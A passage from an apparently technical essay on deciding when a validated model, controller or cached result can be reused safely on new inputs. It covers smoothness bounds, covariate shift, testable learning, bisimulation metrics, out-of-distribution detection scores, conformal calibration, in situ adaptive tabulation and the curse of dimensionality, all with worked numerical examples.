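Suppose the measured error is 0.02, the two constants sum to 2, and the maximum allowed error is 0.10. If D is the distance from a new input to the nearest validated one, reuse is safe as long as 0.02 + 2D ≤ 0.10, which means D can be at most 0.04. Checking this distance can therefore prove that reuse is safe. The number of validated inputs needed to put every new input within 0.04 of one depends heavily on the number of dimensions.

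Engineers can bound L_policy by analysing the policy, although the bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful. Somebody has to assume a value for L_world, because it describes answers that nobody has observed. Data can prove that the assumed value is too low but not that it is high enough, because the answer might jump between the validated points or beyond them. For example, if two validated inputs 0.1 apart have answers that differ by 0.3, L_world is at least 3, but it could be higher. If L_policy is 1 and L_world turns out to be 5 instead of 1, the error at distance 0.04 could reach 0.26.

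In some engineering problems, a physical law limits L_world. For instance, the temperature of a water tank can't rise faster than its heater allows. No such law limits L_world for shopping requests. A stored plan gives the same output for every request, so its L_policy is zero and the guarantee depends entirely on L_world. But replacing "AAA batteries" with "USB-C cable" in a request barely changes the embedding and completely changes the right answer.

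For yes-or-no answers, coded as 0 and 1, the assumption means that inputs with different answers are separated by a minimum distance. If L_world is 10, they must be at least 0.1 apart, so an answer validated at one input holds for every input less than 0.1 away. If the two classes touch, no finite L_world is correct.

### If the old and new inputs overlap

Covariate shift allows an estimate of the new error rate without any labels from the new conditions, provided that every kind of new input also occurred in the old data. The method, importance weighting, counts each old case more or less heavily according to how common its input has become:

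error on new inputs = average over old cases of w(x) × loss, where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose a vision policy has 1,000 labelled test images, 900 taken by day and 100 at night. It is wrong on 18 of the day images (2%) and 20 of the night images (20%), or 3.8% overall. The operator now expects half of the images to be taken at night. Weighting each day image by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each night image by 0.5/0.1 = 5 raises the estimated error rate to 11%.

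The estimate relies heavily on the 100 night images, so it is less certain than 1,000 cases would suggest. A common rule of thumb for this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 in this example. It falls to about 111 if 95% of the new images were taken at night. If the new images include fog and the old data have none, P_old is zero for fog, and no weight can make up for the missing cases.

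Even where two distributions overlap in theory, the effective sample size can fall to almost nothing. For a single measurement that follows a bell curve, shifting the mean by δ standard deviations reduces the effective sample size to a fraction e^(−δ²) of the original, on average. With 1,000 cases, a shift of one standard deviation leaves an effective sample of about 368, and a shift of two leaves about 18.

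Day and night both recur in the data, but individual images almost never do. Ben-David and colleagues note that when the input space is much larger than the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the old and the new data, so the covariate shift assumption is compatible with any pattern of answers. The weights in the example are valid only if the error rate within each category is the same in the old and new data. If the policy fails on wet roads at night and the new nights are rainier, its night error rate would rise and the weights would no longer be valid.

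Ben-David and colleagues also show that weighting can increase the error rate when a learner uses it to choose a new classifier. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The learner can choose only a threshold, and its classifier outputs 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. All the new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, so the classifier outputs 0 for every new input. With weights, the learner moves the threshold to 1, and the classifier outputs 1 for all of them. Weighting therefore cuts the error rate on the new inputs from 100% to zero if the right answer there is still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if the right answer is 0. Ben-David and colleagues interleave the old and new points, as on the numbered line, so that both cases are consistent with covariate shift.

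Even very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related don't necessarily make the data requirements realistic. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012) that the total number of examples needed under such assumptions can still grow without limit as the input space gets larger. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, which are easier to obtain than labelled ones.

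### If the right answers come from a restricted class

Another route limits the form of the rule behind the answers. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan set up a model in which an algorithm receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new inputs. It then either rejects the new inputs as a batch or outputs a classifier for them. The algorithm has to satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

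- Soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has a low error rate on the new distribution, whatever that distribution is.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by always rejecting. But completeness doesn't require the algorithm to accept a benign shift, so false rejections remain possible whenever the inputs have changed.

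One method tests moments, which are averages of products of the input's features, such as the average of x₁² or of x₁x₂. It rejects the new inputs if any of their low-degree moments differs too much from its value under the old distribution. Otherwise, it fits a low-degree polynomial to the old labelled cases and classifies each new input by the polynomial's sign.

The proof works for classes in which every classifier always lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the old distribution. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the gap is also small on the new inputs. The same reasoning shows that the fitted polynomial stays close to the lower polynomial. A classifier from the class that is right about the new inputs lies between the two polynomials, so the fitted polynomial is close to it too,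 even without any labels for the new inputs.

A test that compares only the first three moments cannot distinguish a fair coin flip between −1 and +1 from a standard normal distribution. The two first differ at the fourth moment, which is 1 for the coin flip and 3 for the normal distribution. But with 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree four or less.

These methods are efficient only for fairly simple classes and well-behaved training data. The basic example is a half-space, which classifies an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), by the same researchers, proves a limit on a broad family of algorithms that use data only through estimated averages. When the classifier checks whether an input satisfies two half-space conditions at once, the running time of any such algorithm must grow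 faster than any fixed power of the number of features as the error target tightens. Even a single half-space is hard if one of the two answers is very rare in the training data.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from classification to neural networks that output numbers. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer and sigmoid activations, under conditions on the training distribution. This is an advance on half-spaces, but these networks are still far from the deep networks that most operators would want to certify.

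The guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. When no classifier in the class is perfect on both distributions, the error bound takes the form

error on new inputs ≤ constant × λ + ε

where ε is a target that more data can reduce, and λ is the joint error from the 2006 bound. In world A, λ may be zero. In world B, it may be so large that the bound allows the classifier to be wrong every time. The algorithm accepts equally often in both worlds, and its bound is true in both. No inspection of the inputs can tell the operator which value of λ applies. Assuming a restricted class therefore means assuming that one simple rule fits both the old answers and the new ones.

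The certificate applies only to the classifier that the algorithm has just learned. An operator who wants to assess an older policy can run both on the new inputs and count how often they disagree. The older policy's error rate is at most the disagreement rate plus the certified classifier's error rate.

### A verdict on a batch or on one input

Testable learning gives one verdict for a whole distribution, and CALD gives one for a batch of 128 rows, so neither shows which inputs are safe. A batch can pass even if it contains a few foggy images on which the policy fails, and it can be rejected even if the policy would have succeeded on most of its inputs. Someone deciding whether a car should act on the current camera frame needs a verdict on that frame.

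*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for selective classifiers, which may abstain on individual inputs. The guarantees assume that one function from a known class labels both old and new inputs correctly, but they don't restrict how an adversary picks the new inputs. The algorithm first fits a classifier to the old labelled cases. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with the first on all the old cases but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible. It rejects the inputs on which the two differ and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share, ε, of the new inputs.

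The true function is one of the possible rivals, because it also agrees with the classifier on the old cases. When the search ends, the new inputs that the classifier accepts but gets wrong therefore make up at most a fraction ε of all new inputs. The method also rarely rejects inputs from the old distribution, because each rival agreed with the classifier on a large sample of them.

Suppose the right answer is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. In the validated cases, the answer is 1 at inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 0 at inputs 1 and 6. The answer at 100 must be 0, because any interval that contains both 5 and 100 would also contain 6. The answer at 5.5 could be 0 or 1, because some intervals that fit the data include 5.5 and others don't. The method therefore accepts an input far from all the data and may reject one that is half a unit from a validated case, which is the opposite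 of what a test based on distance would do.

This example depends on the assumption about the class. If the answer could be 1 on two separate intervals, the answer at 100 would also be undetermined. In a class as flexible as large neural networks, some rival can contradict the classifier on almost any unfamiliar input, so the method would reject nearly everything new. It would still satisfy the guarantee, which limits rejections only on inputs from the old distribution.

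The classifier accepts or rejects each input individually, but its error guarantee is an average over all new inputs. If errors are limited to 1% of all new inputs and the classifier accepts only 5% of them, up to a fifth of its accepted outputs could be wrong. The basic algorithm also needs a collection of new inputs before it can accept or reject any of them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a version that generalises to further inputs from the same new distribution, but it still needs an initial collection, which a controller doesn't have when it first meets an unfamiliar situation. Of the guarantees described so far, only the smoothness bound applies to a single input.

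### When one action leads to the next

A controller's output affects its later inputs, so two situations can look alike and still end differently. In the J-turn simulations, for example, a test that compared only speed and heading might not have distinguished a car still settling on its suspension from one that had settled.

Bisimulation is a stricter standard of similarity for sequential decisions. *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Dean and Greig, 2003) defines two states as equivalent if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states. The definition is recursive, so a difference many steps ahead is enough to separate two states. An action that is optimal in one of two equivalent states is also optimal in the other.

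Exact equivalence is rare, so Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced it with a distance. In a common form, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × W(s, t, a) ]

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. W measures how far apart the two distributions of next states are, using d as the distance between individual states. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rewards differ by 0.1. If an action leads to the same next states from both s and t, the distance for that action is 0.1. If it leads to next states a distance of 1 apart, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.0, no matter how similar s and t look.

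This distance limits how much reward the system can lose by reusing an action from one state in another. For any action, the best total reward achievable after taking it in s differs by at most d(s, t) from the best achievable after taking it in t. So if the system takes an action in t that is optimal in s, and acts optimally afterwards, it loses at most 2 × d(s, t). If it reuses actions at every step, always from a state within distance d, the total loss is at most 2d / (1 − γ), which is 20d when γ is 0.9.

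Bisimulation isn't a test on inputs alone, because computing the distance requires the rewards and the probabilities of the next states. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2021) trains a network on recorded experience so that distances in its embedding approximate bisimulation distances. A reuse test can then compare embeddings, much as GPTCache does, but with a distance that reflects consequences. The network still learns those consequences from the conditions in its training data. If a robot's training data include no driving on ice, they don't show what follows a sharp turn there, so any distance the network computes between ice and dry asphalt is an extrapolation.

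## Computing and calibrating an input-similarity test

The smoothness bound allows reuse within some distance of a validated input, but it holds for any definition of distance, so engineers have to choose one to build an input-similarity test. They choose a score for how unusual an input is compared with a reference sample from the validated regime, and then a threshold on that score. Diers and Pigorsch (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that the score alone isn't enough, because a system has to make a yes-or-no decision. The common scores differ in how much they assume about the inputs, and range checks assume the least.

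### Range checks

A range check accepts an input x if each of its features lies between two limits:

lowᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ highᵢ for every feature i

The limits for each feature can come from an operational design domain (ODD) or from the feature's smallest and largest values in the reference sample. The check takes very little computation, and a rejection shows which feature was out of range. But because the check treats each feature separately, it accepts every combination of values within the limits.

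Suppose a policy's input consists of an engine's speed and its fuel flow, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A range check with limits of −3 and 3 accepts the input (2, 2), where both are high. It also accepts (2, −2), where the engine runs fast on very little fuel, although the reference sample would contain almost no inputs like that.

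Some range checks do take combinations of features into account. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a software library for molecular data that includes 11 tests of whether a molecule resembles the training data. One test rotates the axes to follow the directions in which the reference inputs vary most and least, then checks the range along each. For the engine, the direction of least variation is the scaled difference between the features, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which has a standard deviation of 0.32. The input (2, −2) has a scaled difference of 2.83, almost nine standard deviations from the mean, so this check rejects it.

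### Distance to the nearest reference inputs

A nearest-neighbour test scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest input in the reference sample, usually the ordinary straight-line distance:

‖x − z‖ = √(Σ (xᵢ − zᵢ)²)

When k is above 1, a single stray reference input can't make its surroundings look familiar. Diers and Pigorsch describe the score as an indirect estimate of density, since distant neighbours mean few reference inputs lie nearby.

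The test works for reference inputs that form any shape, including separate clusters. If the engine's features follow a bell curve, a sample of 1,000 inputs would have about five within 0.2 of (2, 2) and almost certainly none within 1.5 of (2, −2).

Distances depend on the units of the features. If an engineer records speed in revolutions per minute instead of thousands of revolutions per minute, differences in speed become a thousand times larger and count for more in the distance. Standardising the features solves this but gives them all equal weight, including any that have no bearing on the right answer. The system also has to store the reference sample and search it for every new input.

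### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored sample with two summaries, the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the reference inputs vary little. For the engine, the variance is 1.9 along the direction where both features rise together and 0.1 along the direction where one rises as the other falls. Both example inputs lie 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, or 8 when squared, but each lies entirely along one of these directions:

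- for (2, 2), D² = 8 / 1.9 ≈ 4.2
- for (2, −2), D² = 8 / 0.1 = 80

If the features follow a bell curve, about 12% of inputs from the validated regime have a D² above 4.2, and only about four in a billion billion have a D² above 80.

The formula assumes that the reference inputs form a single cloud, roughly an ellipse in two dimensions. Two equally common clusters centred at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a combined mean of 0, so an input midway between them gets a distance of zero even though neither cluster has many inputs there. A version common since 2018 computes a separate mean for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one. If each cluster is a class, the midpoint is then two standard deviations from both means.

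### Distance in an embedding

None of these scores works well on raw images. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel, even though the picture still shows the same cat. Engineers therefore often pass the image through a neural network and measure distances between embeddings, usually taken from the layer just before the output. The network learns to represent whatever helps with its task, so two pictures of cats should have similar embeddings. The test then depends on the embedding also preserving whatever makes a new input different.

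GPTCache's comparison of requests is a nearest-neighbour test in an embedding. When two embeddings a and b have length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity of a and b)

so its threshold of 0.95 accepts a request whose nearest stored neighbour lies within about 0.32.

Mahalanobis distance in embedding space is among the most effective ways to detect OOD images for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. But its performance varies greatly between classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) linked this variation to large differences in the lengths of the embeddings, which violate the method's assumption that embeddings follow a bell curve. Rescaling every embedding to the same length largely corrected the problem.

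### Tests on batches

A change in conditions can leave every input looking ordinary. If a sensor drifts by half a standard deviation, few single readings will stand out, but the average of 100 independent readings will be five standard errors from its old value. A two-sample test can detect such a change by comparing a batch of recent inputs with the reference sample. It assumes that the inputs in the batch have something in common, such as the same faulty sensor.

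Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, describe two standard tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. For each value z, it takes the share of reference inputs at or below z and the share of batch inputs at or below z, and its statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_batch(z)|

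Each additional feature tested adds another chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. With one feature, a batch of 100 and a much larger reference sample, a gap of about 0.14 raises an alarm at the 5% level. With 1,000 features, such as a classifier's probabilities for the ImageNet classes, each is tested at the 0.005% level, and the gap needed rises to about 0.23.

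Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a similarity k(x, z) that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k within the reference sample + average k within the batch − 2 × average k between the two

If both sets come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the test pools the inputs, randomly splits them into two new sets many times, and counts how often the recomputed value is at least as large as the original.

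Both tests compare each new batch with the whole reference sample, which is slow when the sample is large. Bar-Shalom and colleagues summarise the sample in advance as a set of confidence thresholds, each with a limit on the share of inputs that should pass it, and raise an alarm when a batch violates those limits. In their ImageNet experiments, this method was generally more sensitive than the older tests and took about 100,000 times less computation. Like CALD, the batch test of Nguyen and colleagues, it assesses only batches, not single inputs.

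### Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

If ordinary inputs follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, only 1% of them have a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) above 9.2, so that value can serve as a threshold. Real features seldom follow a normal distribution, and most other scores have no formula for the threshold. Conformal calibration sets one for any score by comparing the new input's score with the scores of inputs held back for calibration.

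The procedure in Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, starts by splitting the reference sample. One part fits the score, for instance by estimating μ and Σ. The other part, of n inputs, serves only for calibration. Each new input then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

With n = 999 calibration inputs and a 1% limit, the test rejects a new input if p ≤ 0.01, which means that at most 9 calibration inputs score at least as extreme. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. It has a 1% chance of ranking in the ten most extreme, so the test rejects exactly 1% of in-distribution inputs on average. Since p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration inputs.

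The reference and calibration inputs must be separate. If a nearest-neighbour test used the same inputs for both, each calibration input would be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, and the test would reject almost everything new. The inputs must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *ConfHit* (2026) restates this condition for a recent use of these p-values in molecular design. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive wouldn't meet it, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the next drive may look quite different.

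Bates and colleagues also warn that the 1% is an average over many possible calibration samples, and an operator has only one. With n = 999, about 46% of calibration samples give a true rejection rate above 1%, and 5% give a rate above roughly 1.6%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% can reject an input only when no more than 4 calibration scores are at least as extreme as the input's. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for all limits at once.

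Combining the p-values of a batch can also raise the false-alarm rate, because they all depend on the same calibration sample. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that, for large samples, its nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the calibration sample. Other procedures remain valid despite this dependence. One limits the expected share of flagged inputs that are actually in-distribution, and *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu) gives a rule that does the same for inputs arriving one at a time.

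Like CALD's limit on false alarms, conformal calibration does not limit false acceptances, because the calibration sample contains no inputs from outside the regime and the procedure does not test whether the policy is right. A score that assigned each input a random number would pass calibration by rejecting 1% of in-distribution inputs, but it would also accept 99% of all other inputs.

Even with a sensible score, the share of OOD inputs that the test misses depends on which OOD inputs occur. In the earlier example with bell-shaped detector scores, a 1% limit puts the threshold at 2.33. With the same calibration data, the test then misses 63% of OOD inputs if their scores centre on 2, but only 0.4% if they centre on 5.

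### Applicability domains in chemistry and materials science

Chemists have long decided where a model can be reused by defining its applicability domain, the range of molecules or materials for which they trust its predictions. A similarity test is more likely to work here than with shopping requests, because similar molecules often have similar properties. This is the smoothness assumption from the previous section, and researchers can check how well it holds on molecules whose properties they already know.

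*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses such a domain in a search for materials whose work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface, is unusually low or high. The search uses a method by Schultz and colleagues, which estimates how densely the training materials fill the region around a new one and converts a low density into a large distance. The method then relates that distance to the model's observed errors.

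The cutoff is a root-mean-square error of about 0.5 times the standard deviation of the property. Over a whole dataset, an error of that size would mean that the model accounts for about 75% of the variance. Errors generally grow with distance, so the error cutoff can be converted to a distance cutoff. The system gives materials beyond that distance lower priority for computationally demanding follow-up calculations.

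Unlike conformal calibration, this method uses correct answers to set the threshold where the model's measured error becomes too large. The threshold therefore gives some information about false acceptances, at least for new materials that resemble the known ones at the same distance. It could also exclude some of the most interesting candidates, since a material with an extreme property may well be unlike anything in the training data.

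Other evidence supports the link between distance and error. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports that a model's error on an arrangement of atoms correlates with the density of training data around it. The choice of features affects how useful the distance is. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) ranked test molecules by their distance to the nearest training molecule, using several descriptions of molecular structure and the trained models' embeddings. Distance in a model's own embedding best indicated where that model would do badly. Distances between structural descriptions were less informative, but chemists can compute them before training a model to see where its errors are likely to be large.

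Some chemists define the domain by the model's uncertainty instead of by similarity. This approach is a form of failure prediction. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) uses it.

### Stored results with a region of accuracy

Flame simulations repeatedly calculate how gas mixtures will react, often for mixtures that are nearly the same. In situ adaptive tabulation (ISAT) stores these results and reuses them. Pope (1997) reported in *Computationally Efficient Implementation of Combustion Chemistry Using In-Situ Adaptive Tabulation* that ISAT could cut the computing time for detailed chemistry by a factor of 1,000.

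ISAT differs from an ordinary cache because each entry has its own acceptance region, which the system enlarges only after a direct check. An entry holds an input x₀, the exact result f(x₀), and a matrix J that describes how the result changes as the input changes. It also holds an ellipsoid of accuracy, the region where ISAT expects a linear estimate from this entry to be good enough. Fush, Bonilla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ISAM*, set out what happens when a new input x arrives:

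1. If x lies inside the ellipsoid of a nearby entry, ISAT returns the linear estimate f(x₀) + J(x − x₀).
2. Otherwise, it computes f(x) exactly. If the entry's estimate was within the permitted error, ISAT enlarges the ellipsoid to include x.
3. If the estimate was not accurate enough, ISAT stores x and its exact result as a new entry.

Suppose the function is f(x) = x², the permitted error is 0.0001, and an entry at x₀ = 1 has an acceptance region that reaches to 1.005. For a query at 1.008, which is outside the region, the linear estimate is 1.016 and the exact answer is 1.016064. The error is 0.000064, so ISAT expands the region to include 1.008. For a query at 1.02, the error is 0.0004, so ISAT adds a new entry there.

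The ellipsoid is the set of every x for which (x − x₀)ᵀ M (x − x₀) ≤ 1, for some matrix M. A limit on Mahalanobis distance has the same form, but it takes M from the spread of past inputs, so it allows larger deviations in directions where inputs often vary. ISAT takes M from the behaviour of the function, so its regions can be long in directions where the linear estimate stays accurate and short where it soon fails.

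ISAT can do this because its fallback is an exact calculation. When the test rules out reuse, the system calculates the right answer and can use it to correct the test. The function also stays the same throughout a simulation, so old checks remain valid. Neither condition holds for a shopping assistant that falls back on a fallible language model and uses shops that change their websites.

The checks still don't prove that every reused result is accurate. An ellipsoid is symmetrical, so when the region in the example expands to 1.008, it also expands to 0.992, where nobody has checked the estimate. This is harmless for x², but it might not be for a mixture close to ignition, where a small change in temperature can have a large effect. *Assessment of a transient homogeneous reactor through in situ adaptive tabulation* (2021) therefore measured ISAT's errors against a separate reference solution,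 and *An improved algorithm for in situ adaptive tabulation* (Lu and Pope, 2009) revised the method, including its error control.

The tables can also outgrow memory. Fush and colleagues replace well-filled parts of the table with small neural networks, trained only on points inside existing ellipsoids. They measure how well filled a part is by dividing the total volume of its ellipsoids by the volume of the box around them, with a correction for the number of dimensions. Overlaps count twice, so a high figure doesn't rule out gaps. Once a network replaces part of the table, the individual ellipsoids there are gone, so queries can no longer be checked against them.

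### What a classifier's features leave out

Image classifiers offer neither an exact answer on demand nor a known limit on how answers vary. Li and colleagues argue that OOD detectors built on such classifiers are fundamentally unsuited to their task. They criticise both confidence scores, which measure only whether the classifier is unsure, and embedding distances, which measure only whether the features are atypical.

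A small experiment shows how the features can fail. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave them almost the same embeddings. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the features of larger classifiers contain for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three sets of images from outside its classes. For each pairing, they trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on the embeddings of both ImageNet and OOD images, then tested it on further images from the same two sources. A real detector would have no OOD examples to train on, yet even the oracle could not cleanly separate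 the harder sets from ImageNet. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining error to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible for any method that uses those embeddings. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because of irrelevant features. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and only some of them separate a given kind of OOD image from the familiar ones. The researchers used the OOD images to select between 32 and 256 directions for the distance, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set were poor for others. For one classifier, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, made the detector worse at detecting close-ups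 of textures and pictures of wild plants and animals. An operator who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect can't make this selection.

The covariance matrix helped in the engine example, but it can make detection worse for images. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the matrix estimated from ImageNet embeddings with one that treats all directions alike. Each step made the matrix describe the ImageNet data less accurately but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images. The suspicious engine input deviated in the direction where normal inputs varied least. OOD images may instead differ from ImageNet in directions where ImageNet images already vary a lot, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight.

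Detectors based on the classifier's output did no better. The simplest uses the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Across 14 classifiers and three OOD sets, its average FPR@95 was 66.5%, so it missed about two thirds of OOD images. Three related scores also averaged more than 60%. Each missed image is also a false acceptance, because it belongs to none of the policy's classes and any label it gets is wrong.

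Unfamiliar images often get confident predictions, while some familiar ones get uncertain predictions because more than one label is correct. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects. When Li and colleagues compared only those photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of the confidence scores fell to about 0.6. Similarly, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to detect at least 95% of unfamiliar inputs from a dataset built from image captions.

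The usual remedies help only in some cases. Training the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved detection on most test sets, but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered images that it should still have recognised. Another remedy adds a class for "anything else". When trained on cups and skyscrapers, this class caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known class of porcupines.

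### Broader training and later evidence

Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. A network that has learned to recognise many kinds of object has more features that might separate a new kind from the ones it knows. In their results, detection is substantially better with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet, than with ResNet-18, a small one trained only on ImageNet.

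| OOD images | FPR@95, ResNet-18 | FPR@95, ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 83.2% | 56.2% |
| Textures | 71.0% | 48.0% |
| Plants and animals | 73.9% | 44.8% |

These figures are for the simplest confidence score. The large network still misses about half of the OOD images. On ImageNet-OOD, even the oracle had an AUROC below 0.95 with this network's features, and the best ordinary detector scored well below the oracle.

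Some of the gain from pretraining may come from test images that were already in the pretraining data. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining. Among the 54 classifiers that Li and colleagues compared, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, though their ordinary accuracy was almost the same as the others'. An operator can benefit in the same way if the unfamiliar inputs in deployment resemble the pretraining data, but inputs from a new sensor fault probably won't.

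Later work has mostly supported the argument, with some qualifications. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar gap between detectors and a classifier trained on OOD examples, across 19 settings and seven datasets. It also shows that ordinary distances can work fairly well. On scanned documents, with one document type held out of training at a time, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.85 to 0.92. But on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every ordinary detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

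Balachandran also found that a flawed benchmark can cause a poor score. One version of the document test treated memos as a new type, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference sample contained them. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555 on that version and 0.937 after Balachandran removed memos from the training data and the reference sample. This error can't explain the result for dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment, since their network had never trained on dogs.

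No detector works best in every case. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites evidence that methods that are good at detecting inputs close to the familiar ones tend to be worse at detecting distant ones, and vice versa. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds that the pairing of classifier and detector alone accounts for over 20% of the variation in detection performance. It also finds that advanced training methods that make a classifier more accurate can make OOD inputs harder to detect, so an operator who upgrades the policy also has to test and recalibrate the detector.

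## Why similarity tests weaken in high dimensions

A nearest-neighbour test can use the same formula for two engine readings and for the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, but an operator learns much less from the result for the photograph. This problem is usually called the curse of dimensionality, a term that covers several separate effects. Some make a test reject inputs that the policy would handle well, while others make it accept inputs on which the policy fails.

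### Covering the regime with validated points

In the earlier example, the smoothness bound allowed reuse within 0.04 of a validated input. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest difference in any single feature (the sup-norm). Each validated point then covers an interval of width 0.08 in each feature. Since 1/0.08 = 12.5, it takes 13 points to cover a line of length 1 and 13² = 169 to cover a square. With ten features, it takes 13¹⁰ points, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹, which would take about 4,400 years to validate at one trial per second.

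Using straight-line distance increases the number of points needed, because a ball of radius 0.04 is smaller than the cube around it. With ten features, the minimum is then 3.7 × 10¹³ points. Doubling the permitted distance to 0.08 lowers the number, but even under the sup norm it is still about 280 million.

A million validated points could cover at most 0.001% of the ten-dimensional cube. If new inputs were spread evenly over the cube, the test would reject almost all of them, so it would rarely permit reuse. The test would still be safe if the assumed smoothness limits hold. An operator could get more reuse by widening the permitted distance, but would then lose the guarantee.

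### Inside or outside the convex hull

A less demanding test is whether a new input lies between the validated ones, meaning inside their convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting inside the hull is interpolation and predicting outside it is extrapolation, which many people expect to be less reliable.

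In high dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the convex hull of the validation sample. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a 1988 theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the sample's hull tends to zero if the sample has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points. With 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

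Embeddings don't solve this problem. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-dimensional embeddings of a pretrained ResNet-18, picked 10, 20 or 30 dimensions at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
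| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These are ordinary test images, and good classifiers label most of them correctly, so being outside the hull doesn't mean that a policy is unsafe. A reuse test based on the hull would reject nearly everything, including inputs from the distribution on which engineers validated the policy.

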